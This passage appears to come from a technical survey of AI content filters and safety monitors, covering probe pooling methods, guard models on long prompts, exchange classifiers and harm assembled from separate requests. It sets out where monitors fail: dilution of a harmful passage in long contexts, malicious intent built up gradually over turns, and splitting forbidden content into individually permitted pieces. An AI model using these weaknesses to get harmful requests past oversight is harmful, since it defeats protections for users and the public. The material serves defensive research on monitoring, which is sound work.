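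When Zhang and colleagues added PAWS examples to the training data, accuracy rose to 85%. Models that cannot combine information from distant words failed even with this training. So the training data, rather than the transformer's representation, caused much of the original failure. Training can teach a transformer to use word order, but a content filter is unlikely to learn this if it is trained only on texts that can be classified by their vocabulary.

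### Shuffling in recent models

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) tested 16 transformers, from BERT to seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Mistral. They represented each sentence by the mean of its activations in the second-to-last layer. To measure alignment, the degree to which the same sentences have similar representations in two models, they computed the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model and took the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

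They then altered the text for only one of the two models. For that model, they measured the distances from each normal sentence to the altered versions of the other sentences, and correlated these with the other model's distances between normal sentences. The results for 750 sentences were:

| Text given to one of the two models | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 |
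| The same words in random order | 0.22 |
| Only the content words and negations, in random order | 0.21 |

Shuffling the words reduced the alignment, which had been 0.47, by more than half. A model that ignored word order would give a shuffled sentence the same vector as the original, so the alignment would have changed only slightly, because of the missing punctuation. The drop is good evidence that the mean of a transformer's activations depends on word order in practice as well as in theory. Paraphrases stayed much closer to the originals than shuffled sentences did, even though paraphrasing changes many of the words and shuffling keeps them all.

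The effect depended on the layer. In the first layer, shuffled sentences aligned almost as well as normal ones and better than paraphrases. Paraphrases began to align better than shuffled sentences within the early layers, and the gap widened towards the middle of the network. Hessel and Schofield had found the same direction of change in BERT. A probe on an early layer may therefore behave rather like a filter on word features, while a probe near the middle has more information about word order.

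ReverseEOL instead measures how useful a representation remains when the words change order. Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 a prompt asking for the meaning of a sentence in one word, and used the last token's activations as the sentence's vector. They did this with the words in normal order, in reverse ("cat a chasing is dog little The") and in random order. The first score is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the cosine similarity of two sentences' vectors and human ratings of the sentences' similarity. The second is an average over 32 datasets for tasks such as search, clustering and classification.

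| Word order | Sentence similarity | Average of 32 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.9 | 44.6 |
| Reversed | 71.3 | 44.5 |
| Random | 65.7 | 43.3 |

The words kept most of their usefulness for these tasks when placed in random order, and reversing them barely reduced performance on the 32 datasets. Reversing the word order makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, so both altered versions are closer to shuffling than to role reversal. The prompt also told the model when a sentence was reversed, which may have helped.

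Lin and colleagues also compared the vectors using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of vectors arrange the same texts in the same way. When the words were in normal order, the vectors from three different prompts had a CKA above 0.9 with one another. Between normal order and either altered order, CKA was only 0.67 to 0.71. Between reversed and random order, it was 0.78. The vectors therefore changed much more than the scores did. Because a representation can change considerably and still support the same task, it is risky to infer a filter's accuracy from how much its vectors change.

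### Role reversal in recent models

Wu and Khosla also tested role reversal, using 750 pairs from PAWS and a similar dataset called HANS. One model received sentences like "The president advised the doctor" and the other received "The doctor advised the president". The alignment barely changed at any depth. Reversing the order of two sentences ("The ball rolled away. The boy kicked the ball.") also had little effect. Changing the logic of a sentence, for example by replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle", lowered the alignment from 0.43 to 0.18. However, this change also replaces a word, which even a model insensitive to word order would respond to.

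Wu and Khosla conclude that the models' agreement on these role-reversed sentences depends largely on shared vocabulary. The experiment shows that differences in role change the vectors little compared with differences in topic, but it does not show that the vectors lack information about roles. The measure uses only a sentence's distances to other sentences and leaves out the distance to its own reversal. For example, both sentences about the president and the doctor are far from a sentence about bicycles. If the reversal moves a vector only a little, those larger distances keep nearly the same ranking, so the alignment stays the same.

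Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked for the roles more directly in four language models. They found little evidence of the roles in any subset of the hidden units, the individual numbers in the activations. But some attention heads, the separate attention computations that run side by side in each layer, captured the roles reliably, whatever the grammar of the sentence. Denning and colleagues conclude that the models can extract who did what to whom, but that this information influences the models' sentence representations less than it influences people's.

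This could matter for probes, which usually use the activations of a whole layer. The model may compute the roles in a few heads, with little effect on the layer's activations. A probe that used each head separately might do better, but this would need testing on texts that a filter has to judge.

### Embeddings as sums of their parts

If a transformer's vector for a phrase were exactly the sum of its vectors for the words, reordering the words would not change it, just as reordering does not change an averaged word vector. Two studies from 2025 find that such sums are fairly close to the transformer's actual phrase vectors.

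In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of 8,956 compound words, such as "bookstore" and "toothache", with the sum of the embeddings of their two parts. An embedding is the vector that a model produces for a text. The mean cosine similarity was 0.85 for embedding models from Google and Mistral and 0.61 for one from OpenAI. Invented compounds like "zoodough" gave nearly the same result for Mistral's model (0.86), so the model had not simply memorised the compounds. Multiplying the parts' vectors element by element, which sometimes worked for older word vectors, gave cosines close to 0.

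Word order could have a substantial effect on the embeddings even with a cosine of 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees. The embeddings of "dog house" and "house dog" could lie on opposite sides of the same sum, each 32 degrees from it, and their cosine with each other would then be only 0.45. Nagar and colleagues did not compare compounds with their reversals, so the true figure could be anywhere between 0.45 and 1. They did try giving the first and second words different weights in the sum, which made almost no difference.

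The BERT results show that a high cosine can be misleading. BERT's cosine with the sum was 0.89, higher than for the three newer models. But random pairs of unrelated compounds also had high cosines in BERT, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. They were well separated for the newer models.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, did something similar with sentences. They used 2,458 requests like "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?", each labelled with three or four concepts (in this case location, theatre name and genre). They averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same combination of concepts, then predicted the average for one combination by adding concept vectors learned from the other combinations. As a baseline, they repeated this with the labels assigned to the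 wrong sentences.

| Model | Cosine, correct labels | Cosine, wrong labels | Right combination among the five nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, a small sentence model | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% |

Llama had the highest cosine and the lowest retrieval rate, because its cosines were high even with wrong labels. This effect was even stronger in an untrained BERT, which had a cosine of 0.988 whether the labels were right or wrong. In SBERT, the fit improved up to the fourth or fifth layer, where the cosine was 0.94, and dropped in the last layer.

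The sums also failed in more than 40% of cases, meaning that the right combination was not among the five nearest. Guo and colleagues suggest that some meaning is not additive and that the labels are incomplete, since a theatre's name can also reveal its location. Their test could not detect an effect of word order, because the labels have no order and averaging many sentences with the same labels removes most of the differences in arrangement. Embeddings could therefore be roughly additive and still show a small, systematic effect of word order.

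### What a high cosine can prove

An undated article by Jina AI, a company that makes embedding models, gives two examples from its own model. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with "the Germany Berlin is capital of", while sentences about a flight from Berlin to Amsterdam and a flight from Amsterdam to Berlin have a similarity of 0.99. Reversing the roles changed the embedding less than shuffling the words did, as in Wu and Khosla's experiments, although one vendor's examples are only an illustration.

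The article also reports averages over 180 synthetic sentences. The cosine between a sentence and its shuffled version fell from 0.95 for three-token sentences to 0.87 for thirty-token ones. Larger models were only slightly more sensitive to word order. Jina AI first suspected that averaging the token vectors causes the problem, but a model that uses a single special token instead gave the same cosine of 0.93.

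These figures do not show that a classifier would confuse the texts. Suppose an embedding model turns "dog bites man" into (10, 1) and "man bites dog" into (10, −1). The cosine is

(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (√101 × √101) = 99 / 101 = 0.98

A linear score with weights 0 and 1 gives 1 for the first headline and −1 for the second, so a threshold of 0 separates them. The vectors' shared first coordinate, 10, raises their cosine but has weight 0 in this score. Subtracting the mean of the two vectors, (10, 0), changes their cosine to −1.

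A trained linear classifier relies on the difference between the two vectors pointing the same way in other pairs. If "dog bites postman" and "cat scratches vet" also have a second number near 1, and their reversals have one near −1, the classifier can learn the rule from a few pairs and apply it to new ones. If the difference points in an unrelated direction for every pair, the classifier will fail on new pairs even when the cosines are lower. Only when the two vectors are identical, as they are with an order-blind average, can no classifier tell the sentences apart.

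A cosine is also hard to interpret without a comparison that holds the vocabulary constant. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) audits AI agent systems that accept a text when its cosine with a reference exceeds a threshold. It reverses the meaning of texts through negation and similar edits, not changes of word order, but the same problem arises because the reversed texts keep far more of the original words than faithful restatements do. About 72% of the distinct tokens in an original and its reversal appeared in both texts, compared with only 6% for an original and its restatement.

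In a design that controlled for word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more than the restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons. When the audit ignored word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 cases, which made it seem that embeddings hardly register meaning. The flight example needs a similar control. "Flight to Amsterdam from Berlin" has the same words and meaning as "flight from Berlin to Amsterdam", so its cosine with the original would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the change of destination.

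Trained classifiers give more direct evidence. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher trained one to detect exchanged clauses, and it did far better with averaged RoBERTa or Llama vectors than with averaged GloVe vectors, so the transformers' averages contained usable information about order. But exchanging clauses often makes a sentence sound odd, and the classifier may have learned to detect the oddness. A test for a filter would involve training a classifier on role reversals in which both versions are equally natural, then measuring its AUROC on other such pairs with different nouns and verbs.

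A high cosine is a problem for filters that use the cosine as the score, such as those that compare each text with stored examples. With a threshold of 0.95, such a filter treats the two flights as the same request. Further training can lower these cosines. After Jina AI fine-tuned an older model on about 11,000 examples of negation and word order, the cosine between "Coffee tastes better than tea" and "Tea tastes better than coffee" fell from 0.95 to 0.88. Lower cosines for reversals help the filter only if real paraphrases still have higher ones.

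## How monitors handle harm that is spread out or combined

A filter for a chat model may have to detect a few harmful sentences inside a very long prompt, or a request that is harmful only in combination with something said earlier. Probes and guard models are better suited to this than averaged word vectors, because a token's activation already depends on the text around it. But a probe must pool thousands of token scores into one, and it can miss anywhere from 3% to 99% of the attacks in long prompts depending on the pooling method. No pooling method helps if the monitor receives the parts of a harmful combination separately.

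### Cutting a text before or after the model processes it

With averaged word vectors, a text's score is the mean of its pieces' scores, weighted by length. For a probe with mean pooling, this is no longer true if the model processes the pieces separately. Let the score of token t be

sₜ = w · xₜ + b

where xₜ is its activation. In a model that generates text, xₜ depends on tokens 1 to t. Now cut a text of n tokens after token m. The first m tokens keep their activations, since nothing before them has changed. The later tokens lose the first piece as context, so their activations change. If S₁ is the mean score of the first piece and S₂′ is the mean score of the later tokens in the full text, then

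S = (m/n) S₁ + ((n − m)/n) S₂′

The old formula would use S₂, the second piece's score when the model processes it alone. The two results differ by (S₂′ − S₂)(n − m)/n.

Suppose the calendar program that should warn about a picnic in a thunderstorm gives "picnic" a score of 0, and gives "thunderstorm" 0 alone but 0.9 when "picnic" comes before it. "Picnic thunderstorm" then averages 0.45, so a threshold of 0.35 flags it, although each word alone passes. Because the probe is linear and the pooling is a plain mean, the interaction between the words comes entirely from the transformer.

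The probe may therefore now flag a whole text without flagging any of its pieces. Context can also lower a score. For example, "thunderstorm" might score 0.9 alone but 0 after "a board game called", so the filter would flag the word by itself but pass the full phrase.

An operator can instead divide the list of token scores after the model has processed the text. The scores then stay fixed, so the old formula holds and at least one piece scores as high as the whole. This lets the operator score a short stretch of text without removing its context.

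### Five ways to pool token scores

The common methods differ in how much weight they give to the highest-scoring tokens:

- Mean pooling takes (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.
- Softmax pooling takes a weighted mean in which token t has the weight exp(sₜ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)), so high scores count more.
- Attention pooling uses the weights exp(aₜ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ)), where aₜ = q · xₜ and q is a second learned vector. A token's weight can then differ from what its score would suggest.
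- Maximum pooling takes the largest of the scores.
- Rolling-window pooling takes the mean of every run of, say, ten neighbouring tokens, and then the largest of those means.

Suppose a newspaper article contains a ten-token passage about a dog biting a man. Each of those tokens scores 5 and all others score 0. For attention pooling, let aₜ be 8 in the passage and 0 elsewhere. The last column is for a harmless article in which one stray token has a score of 5 and an aₜ of 8.

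| Pooling | Passage in 100 tokens | In 1,000 tokens | In 100,000 tokens | One stray token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Softmax | 4.71 | 3.00 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Attention | 4.98 | 4.84 | 1.15 | 3.74 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rolling window of ten | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

Softmax and attention pooling only delay the dilution. Before normalisation, the passage has a total softmax weight of 10 × exp(5), or about 1,484, and each other token adds 1, so the score falls to half its peak once there are about 1,484 other tokens. With attention pooling, that takes about 29,800 other tokens. Taking the maximum never dilutes the passage's score, but it gives the stray token full weight. The rolling window handles both cases because it requires several high scores close together.

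None of the five methods accumulates weak evidence. If every token scores 0.5, they all give 0.5, however long the text is. They can detect harm that builds up gradually only if it shows in the activations themselves.

### Probes on million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues compared such methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes without long prompts and chose the thresholds on short ones. The long test prompts were mostly source code, with a short harmful request somewhere in the text. They measured false alarms on ordinary coding requests lengthened in the same way, to more than 900,000 tokens on average. They also tested the methods on conversations that become malicious over several turns and on similar ones that stay harmless.

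| Monitor | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, gradual conversations | False alarms, harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
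| Rolling window with attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

On long prompts, the first three rows match the arithmetic in the newspaper article example. Mean pooling misses nearly all the harmful prompts and attention does little better, while the maximum catches them all but also flags almost half of the ordinary prompts. Part of the mean's failure may come from the threshold, which was chosen on short prompts. A harmful long prompt could still score slightly above a harmless one even if both fall far below that threshold.

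A monitor that uses the maximum token score is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer prompt. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

The rolling-window probe takes an attention-weighted mean within each window of ten tokens. It missed 3.0% of the attacks in long prompts, even though it was not trained on long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked as well but took 22 times the resources, because their activations do not fit into the accelerators' memory. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, and the rolling-window probe beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of their resampled comparisons. The differences between their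 best designs were not significant.

The probes still had difficulty with conversations in which harm built up gradually. The two that missed the fewest malicious conversations each flagged at least 70% of the harmless ones, and the rolling-window probe missed a quarter of the malicious ones. Its ten-token window can reflect earlier turns only to the extent that the activations within it do. The false alarm rates in the last column are rough, since all are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test contained only 61 harmless conversations.

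### When one alarming term dominates

Technical conversations of ordinary length cause a similar problem. A biologist's harmless question may contain several terms that also occur in dangerous requests, and one such term can trigger a false alarm when pooling favours the highest scores. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to make probes rely on more than one piece of evidence. Their probes score a reply as the model generates it, so they cannot use later text.

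The method starts from the mean z̄ₜ of the last 16 token scores at each position t. Anthropic's earlier probe, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined these window scores during training with softmax weights. He and colleagues instead average the K highest windows, with K = 8:

z = (1/K) × the sum of the K largest z̄ₜ

They also add a penalty during training when the window scores of a harmless exchange vary a lot. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well made detection worse in most cases, perhaps because real evidence of harm can appear in several separate places.

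Averaging the top eight windows protects less against a single extreme token than intended. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one very high score raises 16 windows, and these can fill all of the top eight places. The average can then be as high as the top window's score. Choosing windows that don't overlap would protect better, because each token could raise only one of them.

The probes still improved. He et al. report a 35.55% gain over strong baselines in the share of harmful exchanges caught at a false positive rate of 1%. The baseline's AUROC in that comparison was already 0.974, and the new method closed 31.2% of the remaining gap to 1, raising it to about 0.982. The gain in AUROC is small next to the gain at 1% because AUROC also averages over thresholds that no chat service would use.

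For this reason they mainly report a version of AUROC that puts the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale and so gives more weight to low rates. On harmful chemistry requests, with 100 as a perfect score, the results were:

| Training method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window with attention | 70.1 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| Softmax over windows | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Mean of the top eight windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
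| The same, with the penalty on harmless exchanges | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

The new method beats softmax by 1.7 to 2.8 points. On Llama, its standard deviation between runs is 2.6, so that result alone would be weak evidence, but the method did better than softmax on all three models. The rolling-window design that did so well on Gemini came last in this table. The exchanges here were about 3,000 tokens long, not 900,000, and the training data also differed, so an operator cannot assume that the best pooling method for one kind of traffic will be best for another.

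The choice of activations mattered more than the choice of pooling. Probes usually use the residual stream, the running vector to which every part of each layer adds its output. Using the outputs of the layers' feed-forward parts instead of the residual stream raised the chemistry score by 6.6 to 12 points. On biology, the attention parts' outputs were best for two of the three models. Denning and colleagues had similarly found information about who did what to whom in individual attention heads but very little in the layers' overall activations, although neither study tested the other's task.

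Long professional conversations full of technical terms still caused false alarms. They score high in many places, so requiring several pieces of evidence does not distinguish them from harmful conversations.

### Maximum pooling over learned features

A monitor can also apply a maximum to many features of the tokens before computing any score. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) uses this method to detect hallucinations, which are false statements in a model's answer. This task poses a similar difficulty to content filtering, because a long and otherwise correct answer may contain one false claim.

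The detector uses a small neural network to turn each token's activation into 256 features. It then takes the largest value of each feature over the whole answer and combines the 256 maxima into a linear score. Different features can reach their maximum at different tokens, so the score can use evidence from several places in the answer. The comparison method was identical except that it took the mean of each feature instead of the maximum.

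The maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of four sets of short answers and three language models. The average gain for each model was between 1.5 and 2.1 points of AUROC. The table gives the AUROC for long answers, with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens.

| Language model | Mean, 256 | Maximum, 256 | Mean, 1,024 | Maximum, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
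| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 0.669 | 0.750 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

The lead grew with the length limit for two of the models but not for the third. Fujikawa and Sato caution against attributing this to length, since the prompts and the share of false answers also changed. At 1,024 tokens, the two larger models produced only 69 and 35 false answers for training.

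They also give a mathematical reason why training may be slower with the mean than with the maximum. If only s of T tokens carry any signal and the others contribute exactly zero, the squared size of the training gradient is larger for the maximum by a factor that grows like (T/s)². With 10 informative tokens in 1,000, that factor is on the order of 10,000. Real tokens never contribute exactly zero, so this is an extreme case.

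The order of the steps mattered. Pooling the raw activations before applying the neural network made the maximum perform worse than the mean in nine of the twelve short-answer combinations. A single coordinate of a raw activation usually has no clear meaning, so its largest value over a text may not be informative. A feature computed by the trained network can represent something the detector needs, and its maximum shows whether that occurred anywhere in the text.

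### A case where the mean does better

Pooling that learns which tokens to weight can also do worse than a plain mean. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) wanted to train a probe on one language model and use it on another. Activations from different models are not directly comparable, so they described each token by the angles between its activation and those of 600 fixed example prompts, called anchors. The probes predicted whether the guard model Llama Guard 3 would classify a prompt and its reply as unsafe.

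With these anchored features, attention pooling was consistently worse than mean pooling, both on the original model and after transfer to another. Bakker and Louizos suspected that the labels contained too few unsafe replies. A probe with attention pooling must learn which tokens to weight as well as how to score them, and a few unsafe examples give it little data for learning the weighting. Giving the unsafe replies more weight in training improved the attention probe substantially, but on the whole it still did worse than mean pooling. Stronger regularisation, which discourages large parameter values, helped only slightly.

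On one of the two datasets, the gap was widest for long replies, where attention should have helped most. The rest of the explanation remains open. The training set had only 600 prompts, so there may have been too little data. Attention and mean pooling performed about equally well on ordinary activations, so the result does not show that attention pooling is generally worse.

The task was also easier for mean pooling here than in the Gemini tests. A reply that gives harmful advice may do so in most of its sentences, in which case averaging dilutes the signal very little. Probes that used mean pooling on ordinary activations had AUROCs of 0.965 and 0.886 on the two datasets. Mean pooling can be a sensible first choice for moderately long replies, especially when labelled data are scarce.

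### Guard models in long contexts

A guard model processes the whole text and gives a verdict at the last position, without a separate pooling step. Information about a harmful passage must reach that position through the model's attention, which is a softmax over all the tokens and can dilute the passage just as softmax pooling does.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 open guard models by placing short harmful or harmless texts among neutral Wikipedia passages, with combined lengths of 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the models caught 76.0% of the harmful texts at the shortest length and 25.1% at the longest. Their accuracy on harmless texts barely changed, so the additional errors were mostly missed harmful texts. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's detection rate fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%, while WildGuard's fell from 86.4% to 0.1%. About 40% of WildGuard's outputs at the longest length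 contained no usable verdict, so some of its drop was due to formatting failures.

A second test set repeated each harmful text until it filled the required length, to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Detection on this set fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a loss of 18 points compared with 51 in the diluted set, so most of the loss in the diluted set comes from dilution. Results were similar when the filler was conversations, program code or Chinese text, with losses of 33 to 41 points.

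In six of the models, attention from the last position to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, and the models' preference for the answer "unsafe" over "safe" shrank. Because the texts had become 128 times longer, the passage still received much more attention than its share of the text, but not enough to maintain that preference.

Chen and colleagues intervened directly to test whether the fall in attention causes the fall in detection. Removing everything but the harmful passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping the same amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24.0%, so shortening the text did not help by itself. In a second experiment, they multiplied attention to the passage by eight in the 5% of attention heads that responded most selectively to such passages. This raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same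 change in random heads had no benefit. Weakened attention in these heads is therefore a cause of the fall in detection, though it probably accounts for only part of it.

Two repairs follow from this, and neither requires retraining. The first is to split the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, run the guard model on each chunk, and flag the whole text if any chunk is flagged. The second is to sharpen the attention in the selected heads by dividing their scores by a number τ below 1 before the softmax. In the 100,000-token newspaper article, the passage has 1.5% of the softmax weight. Setting τ = 0.5 doubles its score advantage from 5 to 10 and raises its share to 69%.

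Across five tests and six guard models, chunking improved the main measure (F1 or the share of attacks caught) by an average of 21.8 points, and sharpening improved it by 12.6. On the main test set, F1 fell from 82.7 at the shortest length to 40.2 at the longest without chunking, but only from 85.0 to 79.4 with it. Guard models that were already robust gained little, and PolyGuard gained nothing from chunking.

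Chunking also makes the guard model process most texts at least twice, whereas sharpening adds almost no computation. Because a flag on any chunk flags the whole text, chunking can only add flags, including false ones. The gains in F1 come from test sets with a far higher share of harmful texts than ordinary traffic, where the same false positive rate would lower precision more.

A more basic limitation is that each harmful text in the main test was harmful on its own. Chunking makes a short harmful passage a larger share of what the guard model reads, but it removes the context the model would need to connect two distant passages. The tests therefore support chunking against dilution but give no evidence that it works when the harm comes from combining passages. An operator who needs to catch both can also run the guard model on the whole text, as Chen and colleagues do, although on long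 texts that verdict is less reliable than the chunk verdicts.

### Judging a prompt and its reply together

"Forty minutes at 180 degrees" could be part of a cake recipe or of something dangerous, depending on the question. Anthropic's first system of classifiers for Claude judged the prompt and the reply separately, so neither classifier could detect harm that depended on both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that attackers exploited this gap, and describes a replacement called an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt alone first, then scores the prompt and the reply so far each time the model generates another batch of the reply.

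Anthropic paid outside testers to search for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on most questions in a field. The questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Anthropic set the thresholds of both systems so that they refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats.

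| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |

The second row alone is weak evidence. At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and finding two or fewer would happen by chance about one time in five. The second and third rows together are more convincing, with seven vulnerabilities where the old rate predicts about 15. The comparison is imperfect because the systems protected different versions of Claude, and for the last row Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments to testers.

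The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the two separate classifiers, because a larger model had to process the replies. Anthropic offset this by putting a smaller exchange classifier in front, which passes on about 10% of the traffic. Together with newer models and other optimisations, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. A later version, which begins with a linear probe, costs less than a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that made the model answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

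Training a probe to judge exchanges is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe must give a score after every token. If an exchange only becomes harmful in its second half, a simple training method would penalize the probe for correctly giving the first half a low score. Anthropic therefore concentrates the training on the tokens that matter most for the verdict. The probe can then confidently rate the beginning as harmless and change its score when the rest arrives.

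### Images and prompts that are harmful only together

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, provide a clear case of harm by combination. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, give the example of someone who sends a photo of a fire and asks where to put their cold hands to warm them quickly. The question and the photo are each harmless, but a model that answers "in the fire" has given dangerous advice.

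A test for such cases needs four cells, so that each image and each prompt also appears in a harmless combination:

| | Photo of a fire | Photo of a bowl of warm water |
|---|---|---|
| "Where can I put my hands to warm them?" | Risk of harm | Harmless |
| "What colours are in this picture?" | Harmless | Harmless |

Harm can come from the interaction between an image and a prompt. To isolate this interaction, Lee and colleagues compare harmful image and prompt pairs with partly harmless ones.

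Researchers trained a model on 700 photos, each paired with one harmless prompt and one that becomes harmful only when combined with the photo. The share of safe answers on a separate test rose from 26.3% to 69.5%, and the model refused 7.0% of harmless requests. They then used nine standard methods to look for a direction in the trained model's activations that separates harmful combinations from harmless ones. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.99.

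The direction could reach that figure without capturing the interaction, because only one of the four cells is harmful and an additive score with a suitable threshold can pick it out. A random direction also reached about 0.68 on average, so part of the separation was easy. An exclusive-or design, like the museum cards in the compliance test, would rule out additive scores.

More surprisingly, removing these directions from the activations did not make the model answer unsafely; it either kept refusing or produced incoherent output. A direction can therefore reveal a harmful combination without being one the model relies on to refuse. Lee and colleagues also found that other targeted changes to the activations could undo the trained refusals, so good behaviour on a benchmark can be fragile.

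A filter can benefit from the separation between detecting and refusing, because a probe may be able to flag a combination even when the model would have answered it. But measuring a model's refusals can't replace measuring the probe, and a probe's high AUROC is little help in predicting how the model will behave.

### Pieces that arrive separately

Exchange classifiers and probes can take a combination into account only if its parts reach the model in the same context. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that a filter that judges each output separately cannot guarantee that nobody will assemble forbidden content from permitted parts.

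The simplest solution is to give the filter more context, such as the whole conversation instead of the latest message. This takes more computation, brings back the problem of dilution, and makes innocent material more likely to look suspicious. On the Gemini test with gradual conversations, the probes that missed the fewest attacks raised the most false alarms.

Monitors can also keep records across conversations. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as a matter of computer security, where access controls and user monitoring are standard. Records could connect requests that each look harmless, but only if the monitor assesses the requests together. Just counting flags would not work. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests and the errors are independent, a person who makes 1,000 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one flag.

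If misuse is rare, even an accurate monitor of users would mostly flag innocent people, just as the newspaper filter's precision fell when few headlines were relevant. If 100 of a million users are assembling something harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Security researchers, chemists and doctors would probably be wrongly flagged more often than other users, because they make many sensitive requests in their ordinary work.

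False alarms raise a privacy problem because someone has to examine a person's past conversations to check a flag, and the provider must have stored those conversations and linked them to an account. Storing only scores would reveal less, but scores do not show whether two requests fit together. Some providers may also be unable to retain such data, and He and colleagues give commercial fine-tuning services as an example.

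A provider can use access controls to restrict the most sensitive capabilities to users whose identity and profession it has verified, and keep detailed records only for those users. Other users then lose some useful answers but give up less of their privacy.
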